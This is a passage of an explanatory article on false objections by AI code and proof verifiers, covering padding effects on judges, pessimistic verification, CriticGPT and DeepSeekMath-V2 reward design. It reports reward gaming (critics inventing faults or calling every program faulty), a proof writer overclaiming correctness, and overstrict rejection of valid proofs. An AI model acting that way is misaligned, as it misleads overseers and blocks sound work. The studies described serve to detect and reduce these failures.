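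The newer models therefore make far fewer false rejections, but the longer instructions still raise the rate by roughly half. In the original study, the average across models and benchmarks rose by a similar proportion, from 41.9% to 60.7%. GPT-4o's 73.2% is not a good reason to expect 2026 reviewers to reject most correct code.

The extra output is also useful. When the newer models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their proposed fixes passed the tests. For 100 submissions of which 10 are buggy, Farrag estimates that asking for explanations and fixes would add about two false rejections. A false rejection can waste a developer's time, and it can also introduce a fault if the developer accepts the model's edit. With the defective programs excluded, 29% of the edits that models proposed to code that was already correct failed the tests or didn't run.

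Showing the reviewer the program's output on the task's examples lowered false rejections by only 1.5 percentage points on the stricter labels and 0.4 on the final ones, and the 0.4-point change could be chance. Passing a few examples can't rule out failures on the unusual inputs that reviewers tend to worry about.

### Correct code with irrelevant additions

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, and altered the solutions without changing how the code behaved. The judges reasoned step by step before deciding whether the code was correct.

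One alteration replaced every variable name with 24 random letters. This makes a program longer and much harder for a person to read, but in 80% of the comparisons it made judges more willing to call code correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 64% of correct Python programs before the change and 73% after it, while its acceptance of incorrect ones rose from 19% to 31%.

Another alteration added complete functions that the program never used. The researchers increased the number of these functions for one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on Python programs:

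| Unused functions added | Length of correct programs, relative to the original | Correct programs rejected | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20.3% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 18.4% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 17.2% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 15.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 11.8% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 5.9 | 10.7% | 53.4% |

With eight unused functions added, Gemini wrongly rejected about half as many correct programs and accepted more than half of the incorrect ones. Its average accuracy across the two groups fell only from 71.6% to 68.0%, so the padding mostly made it more lenient, though also somewhat worse at telling good code from bad.

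The result may not generalize to other judges. When Moon and colleagues tested all their models on code with a single unused function added, the effects had no consistent direction. GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct code rose by 3 to 7 percentage points in the four languages with detailed results. They tested only Gemini 2.0 Flash with larger amounts of padding, and that model is now as outdated as those in Jin and Chen's experiment.

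The content of an addition can matter more than its length. In the same four languages, two or three comments that misdescribed the task lowered acceptance of correct code by 11 to 30 points across the four main judges. A misleading comment is a fault in a program, so a critic would be right to object to it. But the judges had to decide only whether the code worked, so the extra rejections were wrong.

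### Why critics can be both harsher and more lenient

Jin and Chen asked models for more output about the same programs, which made the models more likely to reject them. Moon and colleagues kept the instructions the same but added material to the programs that couldn't affect the result, which made at least one model more likely to accept them. A team that asks for detailed explanations and fixes on a heavily padded program could see both effects, and neither study indicates which would be stronger.

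A verdict can also move in the opposite direction from the number of objections. A critic reviewing a correct program with eight unused functions might decide that the program works and still list all eight as dead code. Those objections would be true, and in many projects they would be nitpicks. The padded program would then have a better chance of acceptance and a longer list of faults than the unpadded version. Moon and colleagues recorded only verdicts, so their results can't show whether this happens.

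Real large changes also differ from padding in that the added code usually does something. It can break other parts of the program, and the reviewer has to work out whether it does. In the basic model, a working feature adds many claims that matter to the verdict, while unused functions of the same length add very few. So leniency toward padding is poor evidence that critics would be lenient toward a long, complicated feature.

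To test critics on real code of different lengths, an experimenter would need faultless changes of 50 and 1,000 lines, and the longer one would be difficult to get. Of the 424 short programs that passed Farrag's stricter check, 79 later proved defective, or 50 excluding those that fail only at numeric limits. Those 50 are about 12% of the programs, which are mostly a single function. If a large change contained 20 functions of similar quality, and their defects were independent, it would have an 8% chance of being faultless.

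## AI proof checking and the number of steps

Proofs are the hardest test for a critic because one invalid step leaves the conclusion unproven until someone repairs that step, whereas a program with one broken function may still mostly work. If a verifier wrongly objects to step 12 of a proof and later steps depend on it, the verifier has to reject the conclusion too, while readers of a report can set aside one wrongly disputed claim and keep the rest. Nobody can settle the dispute by running a program unless the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, which a computer can check line by line.

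Mathematicians don't treat every error in a proof as fatal. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts read 888 AI-written proofs to the end and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction or extra justification would fix. AI-written proofs often contain minor errors before a fatal one, so marking only the first error would have been misleading. A long valid proof may contain several recoverable errors. A verifier is right to list them, but failing the proof because of them is a false rejection.

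The number of steps also depends on how much the author puts into each one, so step counts are comparable only when the steps are of similar size. In one of the formal languages that Arkoudas and Batzoglou use, a step can state anything that follows from up to five earlier statements, and software checks that it does. They set the limit at five because some OpenAI models had tried to derive the final conclusion from all the premises in a single line. Such a proof can be valid, but it leaves the reader to work out the intermediate steps.

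### Multiplying the scores of the steps

A verifier can penalize longer solutions because of how it combines the scores for each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a version of GPT-4 to estimate the probability that each step of a solution to a math problem was correct. They multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution, and noted that this creates "a slight bias against solutions with a larger number of steps".

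Suppose a verifier gives every sound step a score of 0.99 and a clearly bad step 0.01. The table compares three ways of combining the scores. (The geometric mean is the product adjusted for the number of steps.)

| Scoring rule | 5 sound steps | 50 sound steps | 5 steps, one bad | 50 steps, one bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lowest step score | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
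| Geometric mean | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

With a pass mark of 0.8, the sound 50-step proof fails when the step scores are multiplied, although no single step scores badly. The geometric mean removes this penalty, but it also passes the 50-step proof with one bad step, because the 49 good steps keep the mean high. Taking the lowest score works best in this example. It can still disadvantage long proofs if the scores of sound steps vary at random, since the lowest of 50 scores tends to be lower than the lowest of five.

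Multiplying the step scores can be fair to long proofs. If each score is the true probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right, the product is the probability that the whole proof is right. Lightman and colleagues labelled their training solutions only up to the first incorrect step, so their model's scores should be roughly probabilities of this kind. If one step in 100 is wrong, a 50-step proof really does have only a 61% chance of being faultless.

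The bias comes from scoring steps too low when they are almost certainly correct. If only one step in 1,000 is wrong but the verifier gives each step 0.99, multiplying the scores gives a 50-step proof 0.61 instead of the 0.95 it should get. Splitting one step into two also lowers the proof's score if the verifier gives each new step the same score it would have given the original.

Lightman and colleagues compared the rules by having the model pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the lowest score, a difference of three problems. Those figures count "neutral" steps as good. The human labellers used "neutral" mostly for steps that were correct and easy to check but made no progress. When the researchers counted neutral steps as bad, which should hurt padded solutions most, the figures were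 77.4% with the product and 77.8% with the lowest score. These gaps are too small to show which rule is better.

The test was also an easy one for the product, because choosing among solutions to the same problem requires only a ranking. If the solutions are about equally long, a length penalty lowers all their scores by similar amounts and barely changes their order. But when a verifier has to accept or reject a single proof, the penalty can make it reject a correct proof for being long.

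### Rejecting a proof if any check finds a flaw

Many newer verifiers write out their objections instead of scoring steps, and developers often run several checks on the same proof. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, studied the strictest way to combine the results, which is to reject the proof if any check finds a flaw. They call this pessimistic verification and tested three versions:

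- The simple version checks the whole proof several times.
- The vertical version cuts the proof into chunks with a fixed maximum number of lines and checks each chunk once, with the full proof in view.
- The progressive version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and so on. It stops after any round that finds an error and doesn't cut chunks below a minimum size.

The simple version checks every proof the same number of times, while the vertical version increases the number of checks in proportion to the proof's length. The progressive version, if it runs for three rounds, checks a very short proof once and a longer one up to seven times. Since faulty proofs tend to drop out early, long sound proofs get the most checks and the most chances for a false alarm.

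Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 300 human-graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A single check accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs and the three-round progressive version accepted 85.7%, so false rejections nearly doubled. Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the shares of correct proofs accepted and faulty proofs rejected, rose from 0.780 to 0.849. These figures imply that the share of faulty proofs rejected rose from about 68% to 84%, which cut false acceptances by about half. Twelve checks of the whole proof reached a balanced F1 of 0.87 but used five times as many tokens as the progressive version.

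Far fewer correct proofs were rejected than if the false alarms had been independent. If each of seven checks had its own 7.7% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof, only 57% of correct proofs would pass all seven. Some proofs were probably too short for seven checks, and checks of small chunks may raise fewer false alarms. But Kong and colleagues got a similar result with eight checks of the whole proof. Their own trained verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs with one check and 79.4% when all eight had to agree. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been 19%. Requiring all eight to agree also raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%. The test set had only 94 proofs, but the gap between 79.4% and 19% is so large that the verifier must have been repeating most of its mistakes, as Mahmud's hardware reviewers did.

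This is good news for running more checks on the same proof, but it's less reassuring about longer proofs, because a new step can trigger an objection that no earlier step did.

#### Were the rejected proofs really correct?

Huang and colleagues then read a sample of the proofs that human graders had marked correct and the progressive verifier had rejected.

| Verifier | Proofs reviewed | Unfounded objection | Minor error | Serious error in the proof |
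|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 apparent false rejections pointed to serious errors that the graders had missed, and only eight were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Models with the same benchmark score can therefore behave very differently. A developer who tried to reduce false rejections by making GPT-5 more lenient would partly be training it to overlook real errors.

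The 15 minor errors are harder to classify. The verifiers had instructions to pass a proof if its only problems were small and easy to fix, so the researchers consider these rejections wrong even though the objections were true. If the GPT-5-mini sample is typical, the model's false rejection rate falls from 14.3% to about 8%, or to about 3% if rejecting a proof for a minor error is acceptable. Those are rough figures from 20 cases, and the reviewers may have been more inclined to agree with each objection because they could see it before deciding whether it was right.

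Missed errors also complicate any comparison of short and long proofs, because they are probably more common in the long ones.

Huang and colleagues also used the verifiers' objections to revise solutions. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points when it answered directly, 17 with revisions based on simple pessimistic verification, and 22 with the progressive version. But its score on Problem 5 fell from 6 to 4 with both methods. The drop could be chance, since each method produced only one graded solution per problem, but the researchers saw revisions turn correct solutions into incorrect ones on another set of problems.

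### How a complaint about style becomes an error

Some false objections start from a harmless remark. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, used the small model Qwen3-8B to check solutions paragraph by paragraph and identify the first wrong paragraph. One solution squared the rounded number 2.8284 and got 8. The verifier accepted 8 as correct but reported the use of a rounded decimal as an error in "reasoning and precision". In another case, it rejected the area of a rectangle on the grounds that the dimensions were unclear, although they were labelled in the diagram. Both cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

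Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model already leaned towards accepting or rejecting a step before it wrote its assessment, and that the written reasons mostly justified this leaning. To test this, they altered the model's internal activity at the paragraph breaks in its review. Pushing it towards leniency removed up to 56.5% of its false rejections on one set of problems, and pushing it towards strictness removed up to 33.3% of its false acceptances. Each change also made the opposite mistake more common.

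So a verifier's harshness depends partly on a disposition that has little to do with the proof. This could matter more for longer proofs, because a verifier that works paragraph by paragraph has another chance to reject at each one. A slightly too harsh verifier might wrongly reject few five-paragraph proofs but many 50-paragraph ones. The experiment compared degrees of strictness, not lengths, so this is still a guess.

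Instructions also affect strictness, but not equally for all models. Zhou and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that told the verifier to recalculate and to be "as critical as possible". The critical prompt mostly led the small Qwen3-1.7B to raise more false objections. On the MATH problems, its acceptance of correct solutions fell from 84.2% to 58.4%, while the share of faulty solutions in which it located the error rose only from 14.5% to 18.0%. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on both measures, accepting 85.0% of correct solutions, up from 83.0%, and locating the error in 66.8% of faulty ones, up from 58.4%.

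Combining several reviews can also make the verdict more lenient or stricter, depending on the method. On harder competition problems, Zhou and colleagues found that a majority vote of eight reviews by Qwen3-8B accepted 92.1% of correct solutions, compared with 78.6% for a single review, and located barely more errors (18.8% compared with 18.0%). A majority vote discards an objection that only one or two reviews raise, while under pessimistic verification one such objection is enough to reject the proof. The vote would therefore probably be much more likely than pessimistic verification to accept a long, sound proof, but also a proof with one subtle mistake.

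Training data also affects how often a verifier accepts valid proofs. Kong and colleagues' experts mostly annotated difficult proofs, many of which were invalid. When the researchers added more of these proofs to the training set, the share of valid proofs that their verifier accepted fell from 66.1% to 56.8%. They then added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' corrections, and the share rose to 81.4%.

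### Objections to steps that the author left out

So far, adding material to a proof has only given the verifier more to object to, but a verifier can also object to what a proof leaves out. Mathematicians routinely skip calculations that any reader could do, or cite a standard argument by name.

Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs in their tests, and they attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. The model often treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and unimportant notation choices as substantive errors. The researchers didn't count the omissions separately, so the result doesn't show how many of the 94 proofs would have been accepted with a few extra lines.

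Strong models may be especially prone to rejecting valid proofs. GPT-5.5 was the best of 11 models at writing proofs, but it accepted only 53.3% of valid proofs on a set of doctoral-level problems. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.5% but was much worse at rejecting invalid ones. Across the 11 models, better proof writers were better at rejecting invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) and tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). With so few models, the second correlation could easily be due to chance. If it's real, one explanation is that stronger models notice gaps that weaker ones miss.

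This looks inconsistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that strong models' apparent false rejections were often justified. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups sorted their cases. Kong and colleagues' categories for false rejections assumed the expert labels were correct, so a real error that the experts had missed would not fit well into any of them. The experts had PhD-level training and read every proof in full, so missed errors should have been rarer than in the olympiad data, though there were probably still some.

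The two groups may also judge gaps differently. Huang and colleagues counted a skipped step as a serious error if it was difficult to fill in. Kong and colleagues' experts counted a local gap as recoverable if additional justification would fix it. An objection to the same missing lemma could therefore count as a correct finding in one study and as excessive strictness in the other. More data won't settle these cases without an agreed standard for how much a proof must spell out.

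#### When more detail helps

Whether an author should fill in a gap depends on how many steps it takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier objects to a particular omission 10% of the time and wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps. Replacing the omission with four explicit steps reduces the expected number of objections from 0.1 to 0.04. Replacing it with 20 steps raises the expected number to 0.2, so the fuller proof looks worse.

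*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. A model rewrote each proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. A verifier then checked each module separately, assuming that the results the module relied on were correct. A final step reviewed all the complaints, set aside those too minor to matter, and matched the rest to steps of the original proof.

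They compared this method with direct checking on 200 AI-written proofs for competition problems, using GPT-5.4 mini and combining eight runs pessimistically. Both methods found around 90% of the faulty steps, but the new method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. Rewriting probably makes most proofs longer, because it states premises that the original left implicit. If so, the verifier raised fewer false objections to a more elaborate version of the same argument.

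The rewriting was only one of several changes, so the whole 28% can't be attributed to it. Barkallah and colleagues also had the model check the rewritten proof in a single pass instead of module by module. This still did better than checking the original directly, which suggests that explicitness itself helps. The rewriting model may fix a mistake without reporting it, so an optional step compares the two versions to catch this. The similar catch rates suggest that such repairs didn't hide many errors.

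Modules also kept each check small, however long the original proof was, so the verifier no longer had to retrieve a definition from many pages earlier. Longer proofs should still need more modules, and each module is another chance for a false alarm. The method should therefore help most with false objections caused by failing to use earlier context, and least with those that accumulate at a constant rate as proofs get longer.

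The advantage looked different on harder material, where rewriting helped the model find more errors but didn't reduce false objections. Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, in which mathematicians had identified 24 errors. With one run, the modular method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections were right. Direct checking found 54%, and 76% of its objections were right. That is roughly five false objections across all 16 proofs for the modular method and four for direct checking.

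Both numbers are low for proofs of this difficulty, partly because the researchers left out proofs on which the referees had disagreed. Those are also the proofs on which a verifier and a mathematician would be most likely to disagree.

### Are longer proofs more often wrong?

A verifier that rejects long proofs more often may be right to do so. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that correct AI-written proofs tend to be shorter than incorrect ones, although some strong models are exceptions. Software checks every proof in their tests, so graders' oversights can't explain the pattern.

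Hard problems are one likely cause, since they can require long proofs and also lead to more mistakes. Poor strategy is another. In some of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's problems, tasks form a pyramid in which each task depends on two below it. A model can prove that the top task is achievable by working upwards and proving a small result for each task. If it instead goes through every combination of ways to complete the bottom tasks, the proof grows exponentially with the height of the pyramid, giving the model many more chances to make a mistake.

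A verifier could learn from such examples to associate length with errors, as the translation scorer MetricX did. That would be unfair to strong models if they solve problems that have no short proof.

A proof can also be longer because its author is unsure what the checker can work out without help. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested models on proving that software written in Rust behaves as specified, with an automatic checker to confirm the proofs. On the 688 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved, its proofs were as correct as those by human experts, but it added a median of 24 lines of proof, compared with 9 for the experts. Much of the difference arose because the model poorly predicted what the checker could work out. In one example, 16 consecutive lines were unnecessary.

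Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that a proof's size did little to reduce models' accuracy in checking it. This counts against a large length penalty, at least for proofs that fit on a few pages. But accuracy combines false rejections and false acceptances. If verifiers became harsher as proofs got longer, they would reject more correct proofs and accept fewer flawed ones, and their overall accuracy could stay the same.

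Zhou and colleagues' results are less reassuring. With the plain prompt, Qwen3-8B accepted 96.4% of correct solutions to grade-school problems but only 73.4% of correct solutions to olympiad-level ones. Harder problems usually have longer solutions, which give the model more chances to raise a false alarm, so length could explain part of the drop. If every step had the same independent chance of a false alarm, the olympiad solutions would need more than eight times as many steps to explain all of it. They probably aren't that much longer, which suggests that the model also raised more false alarms per step because the steps were harder.

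A brief search found no published study that varies the length of proofs while keeping all of them correct. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe a family of logical formulas, named after de Bruijn, that are true for every odd number n and have proofs whose size grows in proportion to n. A researcher could use these formulas to generate sound proofs of almost any length and count the objections to each. However, the proofs contain more deeply nested assumptions as n increases, so the later steps may be harder to follow. To avoid this, the researcher could instead use different theorem-proving programs, which often find proofs of very different lengths for the same statement.

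Testing a verifier on formal proofs like these would measure how false alarms accumulate, but it can't show whether filling in steps that are conventionally omitted prevents objections. To test that, mathematicians would have to take valid proofs written in ordinary language, expand the routine steps, confirm that both versions are correct, and give them to the same verifier.

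## Critics trained to find faults

A critic's training affects how many objections it raises and how many of them are real. In reinforcement learning, each review the critic writes receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of review that score well more common. Some developers reward the critic only for a correct verdict. *SWE-Critix* (2026), for example, describes a code verifier that earned a point for each correct judgment of a coding agent's work. Such a reward doesn't depend on whether the critic's reasons are true. If a critic is instead rewarded for every fault it catches, it can score well by objecting to nearly everything.

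### CriticGPT and longer critiques

In June 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that ChatGPT learned partly from people who compared its answers, and that its mistakes were becoming too subtle for them to spot.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in code written by ChatGPT and check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, with instructions to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise ones. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

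A false objection therefore lowered the reward only if contractors tended to notice false objections and mark them down. Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it contained nitpicks, so the reward for finding real faults was probably more reliable than the penalty for raising trivial ones.

After this training, CriticGPT made fewer false objections than ChatGPT, though still a lot of them, and its critiques of code with naturally occurring bugs could be less comprehensive. To get longer critiques, the researchers added a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. Each of CriticGPT's objections starts with a highlight, which is a quoted passage of the code. The search makes the model begin a highlight, samples four continuations, keeps the two with the best reward-model scores, and makes the model begin another highlight. Four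 rounds produce 28 candidate critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights.

Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 to a critique with two highlights and 0.5 to one with four. With a length modifier of 0.2 per highlight, the shorter critique wins by 1.4 to 1.3, but raising the modifier to 0.3 makes the longer one win by 1.7 to 1.6.

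The researchers tried four modifiers, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights, and used four highlights for most of their results. The code was the same at every setting, so the experiment can't show whether longer code attracts more objections. It does show that one number chosen by the developer can more than double the number of highlights. Because the search always starts by forcing a highlight, the critic would single out at least one passage even in a flawless program.

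Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented bug or a nitpick. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. In the basic model, a higher length modifier raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. McAleese and colleagues measured this trade-off by having contractors compare critiques, so their results are win rates and don't show how many false objections come with each extra real one. CriticGPT offered a better trade-off than ChatGPT.

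The best-known results, both about 63%, come from code with naturally occurring bugs. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. These figures measure preference, not the share of CriticGPT's objections that were right. Its advantage over people may also come partly from covering more ground, because the contractors' own critiques averaged 126 tokens, compared with 310 for AI critiques of code with planted bugs.

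Another experiment gives a rough idea of how CriticGPT behaved on work that seemed fine. The researchers ran it, without the search, on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. So CriticGPT found many faults that people had missed, but in about three-quarters of its critiques of these answers, the reviewer considered none of the objections both real and serious.

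Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those by unaided people. They had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but still more than unaided people's. These human-machine teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, so the people helped mostly by removing bad objections. They do this imperfectly, because OpenAI also found that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented bug.

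All of this involved short answers. Those with planted bugs averaged 396 tokens, and 95% were under about 660. The training data includes one comparison by length. Unmodified answers averaged 313 tokens and their AI critiques 226, while answers with planted bugs were 26% longer and their critiques 38% longer. But the planted bugs are enough to explain the longer critiques.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and invented faults

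The Chinese company DeepSeek took a different approach in November 2025 with a model that writes and checks proofs in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and then give it a score. A complete and rigorous proof should get 1, a mostly correct proof with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. Mathematicians had already scored the training proofs, and the verifier's reward was

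score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|,

provided that its review followed the required format.

A verifier can earn this reward in full even when it invents the error it reports. Suppose a proof fails because of a division by zero in step 9, and the experts give it 0. A verifier that misses this error, invents one in step 4 and also gives the proof 0 earns the full reward.

Models often reject proofs for the wrong reasons even without this incentive. Kong and colleagues scored 11 models on how many invalid proofs they rejected, then scored them again, this time checking their reasons against experts' notes. The stricter test lowered the average score by 12.3 percentage points.

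The loophole applies only to flawed proofs. If a verifier invents a fault in a sound proof and lowers its score, it loses reward because the score is wrong. So the score reward discourages false rejections but not all false objections. If long proofs are more often flawed than short ones, a verifier trained this way would have more chances to invent faults in long proofs without penalty.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether each alleged fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. It learned from experts' ratings of the verifier's reviews. A review gets 0 if all its objections are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. If none are wrong, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it has other problems, such as a score that doesn't match the faults it lists. The verifier's reward then became

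combined reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's rating.

This table works through some cases, assuming that the format is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes:

| Expert's score | Verifier's review | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Score 0, real faults only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Score 0, real and invented faults | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
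| 0 | Score 0, invented faults only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Score 1, no faults listed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Score 1, no faults listed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Score 0.5, one invented fault | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the meta-verifier gives full marks to a review that missed every fault. The meta-verifier is instructed to check only the objections that a review makes, so the score reward has to penalize missed faults.

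The combined reward also gives the verifier a reason to keep its lists of faults short. One wrong objection limits the rating to at most 0.5, whether the review makes two objections or 20. Suppose each objection has an independent 95% chance of being right, and the score is always right. A review with one objection earns 0.95 on average, and a review with 10 earns about 0.80. A single well-founded fatal error is enough to justify a score of 0, so listing other faults risks a lower rating without adding any reward. A verifier trained this way might therefore list only a few faults in a long, bad proof. Shao and colleagues don't report how many it lists, so this is only a prediction from the formula.

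When the reward included the meta-verifier's rating, the average quality of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. Many of the bad objections had apparently made no difference to the scores. The quality figures come from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so some of the gain could come from objections that it rates highly but that are false. Each rating covers a whole review, and a review with no objections can get 1, so 0.96 is not the share of objections that were right.

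Kong and colleagues tested a similar idea against expert labels. They trained one verifier with a reward for the verdict alone and another with a reward that also depended on whether its objections matched the experts'. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the first accepted 65.5% of valid proofs and rejected 67.3% of invalid ones, while the second accepted 66.1% and rejected 72.1%. With so few proofs, the difference could be chance. Both rewards made the model reject more proofs, both valid and invalid. Before training, it had accepted 76.1% of valid proofs and rejected 51.6% of invalid ones. Checking the objections did little to prevent the extra false rejections, and they reduced these only by adding more valid proofs to the training data.

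### Training the proof writer

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. At first, the model's reward was the verifier's score. But the model tended to call its own proof correct when asked to assess it, even if the verifier could easily find flaws. So they required a self-assessment after each proof, basing 24% of the reward on the self-assessment and 76% on the proof. They rewarded the self-assessment for predicting the verifier's score and listing only real faults.

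A writer that produces a fatally flawed proof receives 0.24 if it describes the flaws accurately and nothing if it claims the proof is correct. For a proof that deserves 0.5, the total is 0.62 with an accurate self-assessment and 0.50 with a claim of perfection. The best strategy is to find and fix faults before submitting the proof.

This setup probably encourages longer proofs. A correct proof that omits details gets only half marks, and citing a published result doesn't count unless the writer also proves it. A writer can therefore score higher by spelling out more steps, as long as the verifier doesn't find faults in them. Shao and colleagues don't report whether the proofs grew longer during training.

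As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. To label new proofs without experts, the researchers ran the verifier several times on each proof, then ran the meta-verifier several times on each review that reported a fault. A review counted as confirmed only if most of these assessments agreed with the fault it reported. A proof got a low score if enough reviews giving that score were confirmed, and a score of 1 if no review found a confirmed fault. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

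Without the meta-verifier, the extra reviews would have mislabeled more correct proofs as flawed. Checking each objection greatly reduces this risk, provided the verifier and meta-verifier don't share misconceptions.

### Passing all 64 checks

For the hardest competition problems, DeepSeek's system wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs to address the objections, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The system used this form of pessimistic verification to decide when to stop searching, not as a training reward. Experts judged that it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

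The rule looks very harsh on sound proofs. If each of the 64 checks has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, the proof has a 53% chance of passing them all (0.99^64). Longer proofs would do much worse. If the 1% applies to a 10-step proof and comes from a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step, a sound 50-step proof would pass all 64 checks only 4% of the time.

Real checks aren't independent, however, because one model makes all 64 by reading the same text, and a step that misleads it once is likely to mislead it again. If the verifier rejected the same 1% of sound proofs every time, the other 99% would pass all 64 checks. Kong and colleagues' results with eight checks were much closer to this extreme than to independence.

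Using different models helps less than using the same number of independent checkers would. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes. If 64 checks were also worth only two independent ones, a sound proof would pass 98% of the time.

Correlated errors also make unanimous approval weaker evidence that a proof is right. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Nvidia that scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 Olympiad, one above the gold-medal threshold. The system required each proof to get full marks in all 16 checks, eight from each of two versions of a model. At the end of the contest, its own verifier estimated its total score at about 32 points, and a separate panel of AI models later gave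 a similar estimate. Both gave too much credit to the same two proofs, for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share. If so, rerunning the same checks would probably not have exposed it.

False rejections do less harm in these searches than in a single review, because the writer can try again. If two sound proofs each have an independent 53% chance of passing, there is a 78% chance that at least one passes. But the search then favors proofs that happen not to trigger the verifier's systematic errors, and if false alarms accumulate with length, those proofs will tend to be shorter. The Nvidia system also favored brevity directly, by submitting the shorter proof when two finalists had the same average score.

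### Requiring evidence for each objection

Code offers a way to check objections without relying on another model's opinion. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a critic for competitive-programming solutions that must support most rejections with a counterexample, meaning an input on which the program fails. For a faulty program, the reward has five parts:

| What the critic achieves | Reward |
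|---|---|
| It says that the program is faulty | 0.05 |
| Its code for generating an input runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal under the problem's rules | 0.10 |
| The input makes the program fail | 0.75 |
| It names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

A critic that calls a program faulty and invents a reason therefore earns very little. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, the critic learned to guess. In the training set, 85% of the programs were faulty, so calling every program faulty was a good strategy. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the critic's tool calls fell from about five per program to less than one.

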